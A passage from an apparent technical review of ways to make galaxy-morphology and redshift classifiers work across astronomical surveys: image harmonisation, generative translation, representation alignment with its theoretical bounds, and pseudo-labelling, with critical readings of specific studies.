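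Suguna and Banerjee could have tested the network more directly by running their angle-measuring program on the Euclid images and checking a sample by eye. With 200 galaxies labelled this way, an accuracy of 83% would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

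## Making the images alike before they are classified

Ordinary image processing can remove some of the differences between two surveys before classification. To harmonise the images fully, astronomers convert the pixel values to common units, resample the images to one pixel scale, and match the blur and noise. This requires measurements of each survey's zero-point, pixel scale, PSF and noise, but no labels.

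### The four steps

Pixel values become comparable once they express surface brightness, the light from each square arcsecond of sky. For an image with zero-point Z and pixels p arcseconds wide, the conversion is

surface brightness = pixel value × 10^(−0.4 (Z − 23.9)) / p²

in microjanskys (µJy) per square arcsecond. An object of magnitude 23.9 has a total brightness of 1 µJy. In a DES image (Z = 30, p = 0.263), a pixel value of 100 means 5.2 µJy per square arcsecond. In an HSC image with a zero-point of 27 and pixels of 0.168 arcseconds, the same patch of sky has a pixel value of 2.6.

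Resampling then gives pixels the same angular size in both surveys, so a given spiral arm spans the same number of pixels in each. It is safer to resample to the larger of the two pixel sizes, because dividing pixels adds no detail and correlates the noise in neighboring pixels.

To match the blur, astronomers convolve the sharper image with a kernel, a small pattern that spreads out each point of light. When one Gaussian blurs another, the squares of their widths add. Broadening a 0.9-arcsecond PSF to 1.5 arcseconds therefore takes a Gaussian of width √(1.5² − 0.9²) = 1.2 arcseconds. Real PSFs have broader wings than a Gaussian, so software usually computes the kernel from the measured PSFs of the two images.

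Each filter needs its own kernel, and the survey that is sharper in one filter may be blurrier in another. At typical widths, the DECaLS images would need an extra blur of 0.96 arcseconds in g and 0.88 in r to match BASS/MzLS. In z, the BASS/MzLS images are sharper and would need an extra blur of 0.46 arcseconds to match DECaLS.

Astronomers add noise last because blurring averages neighboring pixels, which reduces the noise. With 0.262-arcsecond pixels, the 1.2-arcsecond kernel reduces independent noise to about 15% of its original level. If the blurred image has noise σ_B and the other survey has noise σ_T, astronomers add noise of size √(σ_T² − σ_B²). The added noise should also have the same texture as the other survey's noise, so they may take it from patches of blank sky in that survey.

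### Why the process works in one direction only

Reducing the blur in the example from 1.5 arcseconds back to 0.9 would require multiplying the contrast of a pattern that repeats every L arcseconds by exp(3.56 × 1.44 / L²). This factor is 1.8 for L = 3, about 10 for L = 1.5 and about 170 for L = 1. The noise on each scale grows by the same factor, so the finest detail remains weaker than the noise.

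To make images from two surveys alike, researchers have to match whichever survey is worse on each measure of image quality. If the target survey is poorer, they degrade the labelled source images and train the classifier on the results. If the target survey is better, they can degrade its images and keep the old classifier, but then they gain nothing from the better telescope.

### From DES to HSC

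Two searches for very diffuse galaxies used only the first two steps. In *DES to HSC*, Thuruthipilly, Junais and colleagues (2025) applied networks trained on DES to HSC images of the galaxy cluster Abell 194 without retraining them. The HSC images reach about two magnitudes deeper than those from DES. The training catalogue contained 18,532 diffuse galaxies and 18,468 contaminants, such as stray light from bright neighbours. Every cutout covered 40 by 40 arcseconds, which is 152 pixels across in DES and 238 in HSC. The team converted both sets to surface brightness and resampled them to 64 pixels across.

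Cuts on size, shape, brightness and distance reduced 170,328 detected sources to 977. Two groups of four networks classified these, and the team kept the 272 that either group accepted. The team then fitted a model to each galaxy's light and inspected the results by eye, which left 159. The same checks on the 705 objects that the networks had rejected found 12 more diffuse galaxies. The networks had therefore found 159 of 171 diffuse galaxies, a recall of 93%, and 159 of the 272 objects they accepted passed the checks, a precision of 58%.

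Few cross-survey tests measure recall this carefully, because most teams never examine what their networks reject. The figure still leaves out galaxies that failed the initial cuts, and it combines easy and hard cases. Earlier searches of DES had already found 84 of the 171 galaxies, and the networks missed only one of those. At least 11 of the 12 misses were therefore among the other 87 galaxies, where recall was at most 87%.

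Nine of the missed galaxies were apparently fainter than magnitude 21.5 in g, a range that contained only about 1.7% of the diffuse galaxies used for training. (The paper prints "g < 21.5", which would mean brighter and contradicts its explanation.) The other three were close to a bright galaxy. Of 101 false candidates the paper describes, about 60% were faint galaxies just outside the definition of a diffuse galaxy, and about 30% were artefacts of the HSC instrument.

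The experiment does not show how much the conversion to surface brightness contributed. To measure that, the team would have to run the same networks on unconverted images.

### From DES to KiDS

In *From DES to KiDS*, Thuruthipilly and colleagues applied the same two steps to the 322,278 KiDS candidates that had passed their catalogue cuts. They trained three networks on DES and kept every candidate that at least one network rated above 50%, which left 28,971. Model fits and visual inspection reduced these to 22,264. The team then removed galaxies that looked diffuse only because cosmic expansion dims distant objects, leaving 20,180 in the final catalogue.

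The team estimated how many galaxies the search had missed by looking for ones already known from other searches. The table includes two sets of ultra-diffuse galaxies, which are especially faint for their size.

| Known galaxies in the KiDS area | Number | Passed the catalogue cuts | Of those, found by the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse galaxies from DES | 2,229 | 1,679 (75.3%) | 1,596 (95.1%) |
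| Ultra-diffuse galaxies from an earlier catalogue | 697 | 384 (55.1%) | 354 (92.2%) |
| Ultra-diffuse candidates from another search of KiDS | 545 | 454 (83.3%) | 423 (93.2%) |

Of the 633 DES galaxies that the search had lost by this stage, 550 never reached the networks, so a better classifier would not have recovered them. Often the KiDS catalogue had split these galaxies or understated their size.

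The cuts also hide some of the networks' errors, because they remove galaxies that the networks would miss. When the team ran the networks on all the known galaxies, including those that had failed the cuts, the networks recognised 2,124 of the 2,229 from DES (95.3%) but only 561 of the 697 ultra-diffuse ones (80.5%). They missed about a third of the ultra-diffuse galaxies that had failed the cuts. Better catalogues would therefore give the networks more of the galaxies they are most likely to miss.

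The 95.1% may be somewhat too high as a measure of transfer. The team drew its training galaxies at random from the known DES galaxies, so unless it excluded the area shared with KiDS, more than half of the 2,229 galaxies were also in the training set as DES images. The 545 candidates from the other KiDS search are probably a cleaner test, and the result for them is only slightly lower.

For comparison, Thuruthipilly and colleagues cite a search in which a network trained on SDSS found about 78% of diffuse galaxies in DES, and 97% after retraining on DES images. The surveys and networks differed from those in the KiDS search, so the higher recall in KiDS does not prove that harmonisation helped.

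### What these two searches leave untested

Neither search matched the blur between surveys. The HSC images of Abell 194 had a typical PSF width of about 1 arcsecond, already close to the DES widths of 1.12 arcseconds in g and 0.96 in r. KiDS is sharper, at 0.70 arcseconds in r. If a galaxy's brightness varies smoothly over 10 arcseconds, about 98% of the contrast remains after blurring in KiDS and 97% in DES. For spiral arms 3 arcseconds apart, 82% remains in KiDS and 69% in DES. Leaving the blur unmatched therefore does little harm when identifying diffuse galaxies, but it could matter when classifying bars or spiral arms.

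A comparison with Euclid shows how much structure ground-based images can miss. The team had sorted the KiDS galaxies by shape during visual inspection. Euclid had also imaged 68 of the galaxies they called elliptical, and 24 of those turned out to be spirals with very faint arms.

Thuruthipilly and colleagues also acknowledge that recall drops for galaxies of about magnitude 22 and fainter in the g band, which are rare in the training data. This matters little for KiDS, which is about as deep as DES, but more for Rubin and Euclid. They add that converting units and pixel sizes does not remove artefacts peculiar to one camera.

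They describe the method as a form of unsupervised domain adaptation, although that term usually means that a model learns from unlabelled target images, and these networks were trained without any images from KiDS. The conversion needs only the zero-point and pixel scale. A different mix of classes in KiDS therefore cannot distort the networks' training, as it can with alignment.

### Training on degraded images

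Researchers can degrade each labelled image by random amounts of blur and noise, within the range they expect in the target survey, and train on all the versions instead of matching a single image quality. The network then learns to use features that are still detectable in the degraded images. This would suit Rubin, whose combined images will become deeper every year.

If the added blur erases a galaxy's bar, keeping the label "barred" is right only when labels describe the galaxy itself rather than its appearance in the image. The alternative is to leave such images out. For one test set in *AS-Bridge*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) took 396 Hubble images of unusual galaxies, simulated how Rubin and Euclid would record those galaxies, and kept only the ones whose odd features were still visible in both. This avoids misleading labels but makes the test easier than a real search, in which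 some features are invisible.

For classes with few labelled examples, such as lenses, researchers can blur simulated galaxies with the target survey's PSF and add each one to a real image from that survey. The resulting images contain the survey's own noise, neighbouring galaxies and artefacts, so researchers don't have to simulate these. This method also lets them use unlabelled target images. Thuruthipilly and colleagues suggest retraining with simulated galaxies, or with examples from small deep surveys, to improve recall for the faintest galaxies.

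If only one class contains inserted galaxies, the network may learn to recognise signs of the insertion, such as unnaturally smooth light, so the other classes need inserted galaxies too. Real backgrounds also can't correct errors or gaps in the simulated objects. For example, a more realistic sky would not have helped classifiers trained on simulated supernovae recognise asteroid streaks.

### Translating images with generative networks

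A generative network learns the conversion between surveys from example images instead of measured PSFs and noise levels. Researchers can translate labelled source images into the target survey's style and train a new classifier on them, or translate the target images into the source survey's style and keep the old classifier.

In *Survey2Survey*, Buncher, Sharma and Carrasco Kind (2020) trained two networks on 5,000 galaxies imaged by both SDSS and DES to turn an SDSS image into an imitation of the DES one. The first, an autoencoder, is trained to minimise the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the real DES image. The second is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator is wrong.

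These two kinds of training lead to different errors. If an SDSS image is compatible with several different DES images, the autoencoder minimises its error by producing something close to their average, which erases fine detail. A discriminator can distinguish such an average from a real DES image, so the generator learns to add detail typical of DES, whether or not the galaxy has it.

Buncher and colleagues tested both networks on 538 other galaxies. They measured signal-to-noise ratio as average pixel brightness divided by its scatter. Compared with the SDSS images, the ratio was about 2.2 times as high in real DES images, 2.3 times in the GAN's images and 3.9 times in the autoencoder's. The autoencoder's images were therefore smoother than real DES images. Both networks' images were also generally blurrier than the real ones. From some SDSS images spoiled by large artefacts, the autoencoder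 produced a clean galaxy that was probably partly made up. The researchers did not test a classifier on any of these images.

Surveys that hardly overlap offer few such pairs. A CycleGAN, the type of GAN that Buncher and colleagues used, can also learn from unpaired images. A generator G translates images from the first survey to the second, and another generator, F, translates them back. The loss includes the round-trip error |F(G(x)) − x|, which is large if F fails to recover the original image x. But a small round-trip error does not guarantee that a galaxy keeps its class, because G could swap smooth and featured galaxies and F could swap them back.

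Ribli (2019), in *Exploring domain adaptation with generative adversarial networks for galaxy images*, trained CycleGANs on unpaired images, including SDSS and DES galaxies. Even after a million training steps, the discriminators could still distinguish translated images from real ones. Bright galaxies often came out noisy, and missing spiral structure was a general problem. For one spiral galaxy that both surveys had imaged, the imitation DES image lacked any detailed structure. If such images kept the label "spiral", they would be poor training data for a DES classifier. Building that classifier was the project's eventual aim, but Ribli left building and testing it to future work.

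Newer projects make images from ground-based telescopes look more like those from space telescopes. Kahn, Hausen and colleagues (2026), in *Neo*, turn each HSC pixel into 36 smaller ones and report that measurements of galaxy shape became 2 to 10 times more accurate, judged against real Hubble images. Erukude and Shamir (2026), in *Amplifying the imaging power of digital sky surveys with space telescopes data*, trained a GAN on 20,000 pairs of Legacy Surveys and Hubble images. They reason that galaxies have repetitive shapes, so a network can complete a faint pattern from what it has learned about other galaxies, but this reasoning is weakest for unusual galaxies.

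### Tests for invented and erased structure

Erukude and Shamir ran a program that sorts galaxies into ellipticals and spirals on 1,000 translated images and on real Hubble images of the same galaxies. The program assigned different classes to the two images in 45 cases. They did not report the same comparison for the original ground-based images, so it is unclear how much the translation helped. Agreement on two broad classes is also weak evidence that the translation reproduces bars, faint arms or lenses correctly.

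Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation on deep learning-based galaxy image translation models*, tested how much information survives translation. They trained three kinds of network on 5,258 pairs of images to translate SDSS images into the style of the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope Legacy Survey (CFHTLS). They then used another network to estimate redshifts from the translated images and compared the estimates with accurate values from spectra. Redshift estimates depend on subtle combinations of colour, brightness and shape, so they can reveal losses the eye can't see.

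A redshift network trained on real CFHTLS images did poorly on all the translated ones. It did worst on those from a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step. Its estimates from those images had a typical scatter of 0.21 (as a fraction of 1 + z), although every galaxy had a redshift below 0.4. When Ruan and colleagues trained the redshift network on translated images, the results improved greatly but remained worse than those from the original SDSS images. Translation had therefore changed how the images carried redshift information and destroyed some of it.

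By analogy, a shape classifier trained on real images may fail on translated ones. Ribli had planned the reverse, training a network on translated images and then using it to classify real ones, but Ruan and colleagues did not test this. Their translation networks tended to make the smallest galaxies too large and the roundest too elongated. The researchers also warn that smoother images may have lost real detail.

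Zhang and colleagues avoid producing a single answer. They point out that translation between Rubin and Euclid is ambiguous in both directions, because Rubin's images are blurrier and Euclid's visible camera has only one broad filter, which records little colour. Their diffusion model learns a gradual path between the Euclid image x_E and the Rubin image x_R of the same galaxy. At a fraction m of the way, the image is

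x_m = (1 − m) x_E + m x_R + √(m(1 − m)) ε,

where ε is random noise. The network learns to estimate ε and so to work back towards the Euclid image. Different random noise gives different plausible images. If researchers classified many versions of a galaxy and averaged the results, the final probability could reflect what the blur had hidden, provided that the versions occurred with the right frequencies.

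Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 110,000 ordinary simulated galaxies and then tested it on lenses. In one example, the real Euclid image contained part of an Einstein ring, the circle of light that forms when a lens and a more distant galaxy line up almost exactly. The model redrew the arc as three points, even though it had started from a mixture that included the real Euclid image. They use such mismatches to find lenses, but this works only where both telescopes have observed the same object. Where only a Rubin image exists, there would be no real Euclid image to check against, and a classifier could receive three points instead of an arc.

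## Aligning the classifier's representation with unlabelled images

Alignment changes the network rather than the images. The network trains on labelled images from the source survey and unlabelled images from the target survey. It learns to classify from the labels, and an extra loss term penalises differences between its representations of the two surveys. If training makes these representations statistically alike, the final stage of the classifier, which learns only from source labels, may also work on the target survey.

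### The argument for alignment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove the theorem behind this idea. Let h be a classifier with two possible answers that gets a fraction ε_S(h) of source images wrong and a fraction ε_T(h) of target images. For every h in a given family of classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ.

Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs of classifiers. The last term is λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where h* is the single classifier with the lowest total error on the two surveys.

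The proof has three steps, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose h misclassifies 6% of source images, while h* misclassifies 3% of source images and 5% of target images. The two can disagree on a source image only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 9% of source images. If d is 0.2, they disagree on at most 9% + 10% = 19% of target images. Finally, h can be wrong about a target image only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, so h is wrong on at most 19% + 5% = 24% of target images. The formula gives the same result, 6% + 10% + 8% = 24%.

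The argument for alignment applies this bound to classifiers that work on a network's representation. It has four premises:

1. The target error is at most ε_S + ½ d + λ.
2. Training on source labels makes ε_S small.
3. Training on unlabelled images from both surveys makes d small.
4. λ is small, and it stays small while training changes the representation.

If all four are true, the target error is small. The theorem establishes the first, and researchers can test the second and third without target labels. They can estimate d by counting disagreements between classifiers, which doesn't require knowing which classifier is right. But λ includes the error of h* on the target survey, which they can't measure without target labels. Two target surveys with identical images and different labelling rules would have the same d but could have very different values of λ.

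An earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, defends the fourth premise. It argues that in realistic problems the labelling rule is about equally simple in both domains, so some classifier should suit both. This is plausible for telling a large spiral from an elliptical, but less so for fine structure. In the earlier example of 300 discs, 10 bars were invisible in the sharp survey and 50 in the blurry one. If the label describes the galaxy itself and the image contains no other clue, even the best classifier gets 3% of the discs wrong in the first survey and 17% in the second, so λ, their sum, is 0.20.

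The bound also treats the representation as fixed, whereas alignment changes it. A network can reduce d by discarding whatever differs between the surveys, including information needed for classification. The source labels limit this loss for source images, but the target images have no labels to do the same. Training could even swap smooth and featured galaxies in the target survey, as in the earlier example, without increasing either the source error or d.

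A small distance does not help if the source error is large. Ben-David and colleagues showed this with a program that labels words by grammatical role, trained on financial news and tested on medical abstracts. Randomly combining the original features into 200 numbers cut the proxy A-distance from 1.80 to 0.22, but the error on medical text rose from 25% to 56% because the combinations lost much of the grammatical information. A method based on words used in similar ways in both kinds of text gave a distance of 0.21 and an error of 22%.

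*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that the fourth premise is still needed under covariate shift. In an example adapted from the paper, 100 target images and 100 source images alternate along a line, starting with a target image. Every target galaxy is featured and every source galaxy is smooth. The only classifiers allowed are those that call every image before some cut-off featured and the rest smooth. No image occurs in both surveys, so a single labelling rule fits both, and covariate shift holds. Any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of images from each survey, so d is 0.02. Yet a classifier that calls everything smooth is always right on the source survey and always wrong on the target survey. λ is 0.99, so the bound is 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.

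Such a case is unlikely in real surveys, but unlabelled images alone cannot rule it out. Ben-David and colleagues show that covariate shift and a small distance between the source and target distributions are not enough to guarantee that a method without target labels will succeed.

The bound is also too loose to certify a particular network. Estimating d from m unlabelled images per survey adds a correction of

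4 √( (2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ),

where v measures the flexibility of the family of classifiers and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. For a linear classifier working on 256 numbers, v is 257. With 40,000 images from each survey and 95% confidence, the correction is about 1.5, although an error rate can never exceed 1. The theorem therefore suggests what to minimise but does not predict the resulting accuracy.

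### Two ways to align

One method adds a distance between the representations, such as MMD or the Sinkhorn divergence, to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + β × distance

Each training step uses a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images. The network computes a representation for every image. The classification loss uses only the source images, and the distance uses both batches. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total. If β is too small, the representations of the two surveys' images stay different. If it is too large, the network can reduce the total by giving every image nearly the same representation, which brings the distance close to zero but makes classification impossible.

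The other method turns the domain classifier, which so far served only to measure the shift, into an adversary. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, it learns at the same time as the rest of the network, which learns to make its task harder. Let θ_f be the weights that compute the representation, θ_y those of the galaxy classifier and θ_d those of the domain classifier. With classification loss L_y, domain loss L_d and step size r, each training step makes three changes:

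θ_f ← θ_f − r ( ∂L_y/∂θ_f − β ∂L_d/∂θ_f )

θ_y ← θ_y − r ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − r β ∂L_d/∂θ_d

The second and third lines are ordinary training. In the first, the minus sign before β changes the representation in the direction that increases the domain classifier's loss. Suppose increasing one weight in θ_f raises L_y at a rate of 0.2 and L_d at a rate of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so training decreases the weight, which improves classification. With β = 1, the bracket is −0.3, so training increases the weight, which makes the surveys harder to distinguish but classification slightly worse.

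Standard software can do all this in one pass with a gradient reversal layer between the representation and the domain classifier. The layer passes the representation on unchanged, but reverses the sign of the adjustments when the software works backwards through the network to calculate them.

Adversarial training doesn't require researchers to choose a distance measure, but it can remove only the differences that the domain classifier detects. The paper therefore recommends using a domain classifier at least as flexible as the classifier that assigns the labels. Otherwise the domain classifier could fail to tell the surveys apart even though they still differ in ways that affect the labels.

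### First tests on merging galaxies

Ćiprijanović, Jenkins and colleagues (2020) tried both methods on simulated images that differed only in noise, in *Domain adaptation techniques for improved cross-domain study of galaxy mergers*. Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) ran a fuller test in *DeepMerge II*. They trained networks to separate mergers from other galaxies, using 15,426 distant galaxies from the Illustris simulation that were made to look like Hubble images.

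Without alignment, a small network with about 175,000 weights was 85% accurate on clean images and 58% on noisy ones, where it found only 8% of the mergers. In *DeepAdversaries*, noise instead made a network call most galaxies mergers, so the direction of such errors is hard to predict. MMD raised the small network's accuracy on noisy images to 77%, and an adversary raised it to 79%. For the much larger ResNet18, the best version of alignment raised accuracy from 60% to 75%. These figures come from one random seed, so the small difference between MMD and the adversary means little.

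The team then tried to transfer a classifier from simulated nearby galaxies to real SDSS images. Alignment alone did no better than guessing, even after they searched for good settings. Alignment worked only when they combined MMD with transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on the distant galaxies.

The initial failure has two likely causes in the data. First, the simulated set had only 44 distinct mergers, which the team rotated, mirrored and zoomed to make 3,000 images. Second, most of the SDSS mergers had two bright cores, while many of the simulated ones had already settled into a single system. Such a difference can increase λ. But the later success means that some network could classify both sets better than guessing, so a large λ cannot fully explain the failure. The first attempts had also failed to find such a network.

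### SIDDA: alignment with fewer settings to choose

Both methods depend on β, and the best value varies between datasets. This is awkward when the target survey has no labels, because researchers cannot choose β by checking which value gives the highest target accuracy. Pandya and colleagues designed SIDDA to make most of these choices during training. It uses the Sinkhorn divergence as the alignment loss, L_DA, and combines it with the classification loss, L_CE:

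L = L_CE / (2η₁²) + L_DA / (2η₂²) + log |η₁η₂|

The network learns η₁ and η₂ along with its other weights. A small η gives its loss a large weight. If a loss stayed fixed at some value, the best η² would equal that value, so the formula gives smaller losses larger weights and prevents either loss from dominating merely because its numbers are larger. (The paper says that the logarithm keeps η from shrinking to zero. In fact the logarithm favours a small η, and the two loss terms prevent the collapse.)

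SIDDA also requires η₂ to be at least a quarter of η₁, so alignment gets at most 16 times the weight of classification. In the test on noisy handwritten digits, the alignment loss was about a tenth of the classification loss before weighting. After weighting, the two were similar in size, though the classification loss was still larger.

The Sinkhorn divergence has its own setting, σ. SIDDA sets it to 5% of the largest distance between a source and a target representation in the batch, but never below 0.01. Early in training, when the two surveys' representations are far apart, σ is large and the divergence is closer to MMD. As the representations move closer together, σ shrinks and the divergence approaches the Wasserstein distance, which is slower to compute.

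Training begins with a warm-up that uses only the classification loss, so that the representation separates the classes before alignment starts. For galaxies, the warm-up took 20 or 30 of at most 100 passes through the data, depending on the network. Pandya and colleagues adjusted its length for each experiment, so SIDDA is not fully automatic. They chose which version of a network to keep by adding the source classification loss and the alignment loss on held-back images. This method suits a new survey because it requires no target labels.

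On the noisy digits, SIDDA gave an ordinary network a target accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 71.7% to 74.9% for three fixed choices of the weights. The gain over the best fixed choice is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, so the main advantage is not having to search for good weights. MMD did much worse, reaching 68.9%, compared with 68.3% without alignment. But it used a single fixed kernel width, whereas *DeepMerge II* combined several, so a better choice of kernel widths might have reduced the gap. The Wasserstein distance reached 75.5% and took more than twice as long to train.

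### Networks that respect rotation and reflection

Pandya and colleagues also combined SIDDA with their symmetric networks, which have rotation and reflection built in. Their main design, D₄, applies each filter in eight orientations (four quarter turns and their mirror images) and combines the responses, so turning an image by 90 degrees doesn't change its representation.

On the noisy digits, the Jensen-Shannon distance between source and target representations was smaller for the symmetric networks at the end of the warm-up, before alignment began. Alignment also helped more as the symmetry increased, raising target accuracy from 63.7% to 75.4% for a network with only one reflection built in, and from 71.7% to 89.0% for one with eight rotations and eight reflections.

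The table shows accuracy on two harder tests, averaged over three training runs. In the first, SDSS is the source and the Legacy Surveys (called DESI in Galaxy Zoo) are the target. In the second, the networks learned to recognize seven kinds of landscape, such as city, desert and coast, from overhead optical images and then classified radar images.

| Network | SDSS (source) | DESI (target) | Optical (source) | Radar (target) |
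|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.5% | 70.7% | 76.1% | 31.3% |
| Ordinary, with SIDDA | 81.6% | 77.5% | 71.3% | 36.8% |
| Symmetric | 86.7% | 79.5% | 88.7% | 45.3% |
| Symmetric, with SIDDA | 87.6% | 83.1% | 88.1% | 48.1% |

For galaxies, switching from the ordinary network to the symmetric one raised target accuracy by 8.8 points without any target images. Alignment raised it by almost 7 points for the ordinary network and 3.6 for the symmetric one, so switching networks helped more than alignment if only one change was made.

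However, much of the gain from symmetry was a general improvement in accuracy, since the symmetric network was also 5.2 points more accurate on SDSS itself. Symmetry alone reduced the difference between source and target accuracy from 10.8 points to 7.2, while alignment alone reduced it to about 4. The two effects also overlap, because alignment added less to the symmetric network than to the ordinary one, unlike in the digit test.

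The radar results are much weaker. For the symmetric network, the gain of 2.8 points is smaller than the variation between runs, which was 4.3 points before alignment. For the ordinary network, target accuracy rose by 5.5 points, but source accuracy fell by almost as much. Pandya and colleagues suggest that patterns learned from optical images may not apply to radar. They found that the classes formed no clear groups in the representation even before alignment, so matching the two overall distributions did little to match each class.

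They propose also aligning earlier layers of the network, using an adversary, or using a larger network. Training one network on labelled images of both kinds would be a useful check. If it did well on both, λ would be small, and the alignment method would be at fault. If it did badly, λ might be large, and better alignment alone would not be enough.

### Calibration and the lower bound

Alignment also improved calibration for galaxies. On DESI images, the expected calibration error fell from 0.324 to 0.301 for the ordinary network and from 0.271 to 0.241 for the symmetric one. Here too, changing the architecture helped more than aligning the ordinary network. But even in the best case, confidence and accuracy differ by 24 percentage points on average, so the probabilities remain unreliable.

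Calibration became worse on radar images, where the symmetric network's calibration error rose from 0.407 to 0.452 although its accuracy rose slightly. Nobody could have detected this from the alignment loss, because calibration depends on the target labels. The radar figures contradict a statement in the paper that target calibration improved in every experiment.

Pandya and colleagues support alignment with the lower bound mentioned earlier, which says that the target loss is at least the source loss minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. A smaller distance raises this bound, though they argue the reverse. With a source loss of 0.5, reducing the distance from 0.3 to zero raises the minimum target loss from 0.2 to 0.5. A guarantee of success would need an upper bound on the target loss, such as the one by Ben-David and colleagues, which again includes the unknown λ.

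### From simulated galaxies to SDSS

The gain was much larger when Brauer and colleagues aligned galaxies from the TNG50 simulation with real SDSS galaxies, the target. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 87.3%, and macro-F1 rose from 0.298 to 0.626. Aligning them with an adversary instead gave an accuracy of 86.5%, so the choice between the two kinds of alignment mattered little.

The method adds a penalty for poorly matched images to the usual distance. It finds the nearest target representation for each source representation in a batch, then penalises the few source representations that are farthest from their nearest target. The aim is to match spirals with spirals and ellipticals with ellipticals, which an overall distance does not ensure. Because the penalty uses no labels, it can favour the right matches only if galaxies of the same class already have fairly similar representations. This is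 one reason to start with a warm-up, which here lasts 20 passes through the data.

Accuracy and macro-F1 differ because spirals dominate the data, while ellipticals are less common and irregulars are rare. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on spirals, whereas macro-F1 weights the three classes equally. If F1 were, hypothetically, 0.93 for spirals and 0.80 for ellipticals, a macro-F1 of 0.626 would imply only 0.15 for irregulars. An astronomer could use such a classifier to select a large sample of spirals, but might get a poor sample of irregulars.

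The size of the gain also depends on the unaligned network's weak starting point of 46.8%. If spirals make up more than half of the SDSS sample, always answering "spiral" would have done better. The reported result is from peak performance, after 197 of 200 passes. If the researchers used SDSS labels to find that peak, the result is somewhat optimistic for a survey without labels. They describe the work as preliminary and plan to apply the method to Rubin images.

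### Redshifts across the HSC fields

Alignment can also help within a single survey. HSC's deep fields differ in depth, blur and foreground dust, and only one small field, in the COSMOS region, has redshifts for a large and representative sample of faint galaxies. Treyer, Ait-Ouahmed and colleagues (2025), in *The Domain Adaptation Problem in photometric redshift estimation*, trained a network on about 155,000 of these galaxies to estimate redshifts from images in six filters, by classifying each galaxy into one of 360 narrow redshift ranges. For each of the other fields, they added an adversary and 100,000 unlabelled galaxies.

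They tested the results in three ways. In a field called DEEP2, alignment clearly improved the estimates for galaxies with known redshifts, most of which are bright. It also made the distribution of estimated redshifts for the whole field much more like that of COSMOS. This second test is weaker because alignment itself pushes the two fields towards the same distribution, whether or not the individual estimates are right.

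The third test used about 1,600 DEEP2 galaxies that a special filter had picked out as probably having a redshift near 1.47. Alignment brought their estimated redshifts closer to 1.47 and reduced the number of large errors. This is better evidence because it concerns particular galaxies, including faint ones. But the benefit varied between fields, and in one part of the XMM field, the unaligned network's estimates agreed better with the confirmed redshifts of such galaxies.

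Treyer and colleagues also trained a network without an adversary, adding labelled DEEP2 galaxies (those with known redshifts) to the training set. The estimates for other labelled DEEP2 galaxies improved greatly, but the redshift distribution for the whole field got worse. The network had apparently learned to recognise DEEP2 images and give them redshifts in the range of the few labelled examples. It would have scored well in a test on labelled galaxies alone, even though it did badly on the faint galaxies that make up most of the field.

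With alignment, too many faint galaxies still had estimated redshifts near 1. The researchers could not tell whether this was an error, because they had smoothed the COSMOS redshift distribution before training to remove the effect of large galaxy clusters, and this may have removed some real galaxies near that redshift. Adversarial alignment might also match a faint galaxy in one field with a bright one in another. To prevent this, the researchers paired galaxies of similar brightness during alignment, but it made no significant difference.

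## Pseudo-labels, clustering and unknown classes

Alignment can match two surveys overall but still pair spirals in one with ellipticals in the other. Pseudo-labels are meant to match the surveys class by class. The network assigns a class to each target image, trains on these classes as labels, then assigns new ones and trains again.

### The cluster assumption

Pseudo-labels help only if images of one class form a cluster in the representation, with few images in the gaps between clusters. In *Cross-domain Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) also assume that images of the same class lie close together whichever dataset they come from. If that holds, a target galaxy that lies near the source survey's spirals in the representation is probably a spiral.

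This assumption is more plausible for some questions about galaxies than for others. Edge-on discs look very different from face-on ones, but bars range from strong to barely visible, so there may be no gap between weakly barred and unbarred galaxies.

Another method, FixMatch, relies on the idea that distorting an image should not change its class. *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (Slijepcevic, Scaife and colleagues, 2022) applied it to radio galaxies, whose jets emit radio waves. The network first classifies a rotated or mirrored copy of an unlabelled image. If it gives one class a probability of at least 95%, that class becomes the pseudo-label for a heavily distorted copy, which might be sheared or have altered contrast. The distortions have to suit the images. Random cropping made the results much worse, probably because radio images are mostly empty and many crops contained nothing.

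### How a wrong guess reinforces itself

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes the main danger of pseudo-labels, confirmation bias. A network trained on a wrong pseudo-label becomes more confident in the mistake and is likely to repeat it in the next round.

The result of k-means clustering can depend heavily on the starting guess. The method starts with one centre per class. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Suppose each image is represented by a single number, which in the source survey is 0 for smooth galaxies and 10 for featured ones. K-means starts from those two values on a target survey with equal numbers of both classes.

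If the new telescope adds 4 to every number, smooth galaxies move from 0 to 4 and featured ones from 10 to 14. Each group is still nearest to its own centre, so the centres move to 4 and 14 and every pseudo-label is right. If the telescope adds 6 instead, the groups are at 6 and 16, and both are nearest to the "featured" centre, which moves to 11. The smooth galaxies at 6 are still closer to 11 than to the "smooth" centre at 0, so every galaxy keeps the label "featured".

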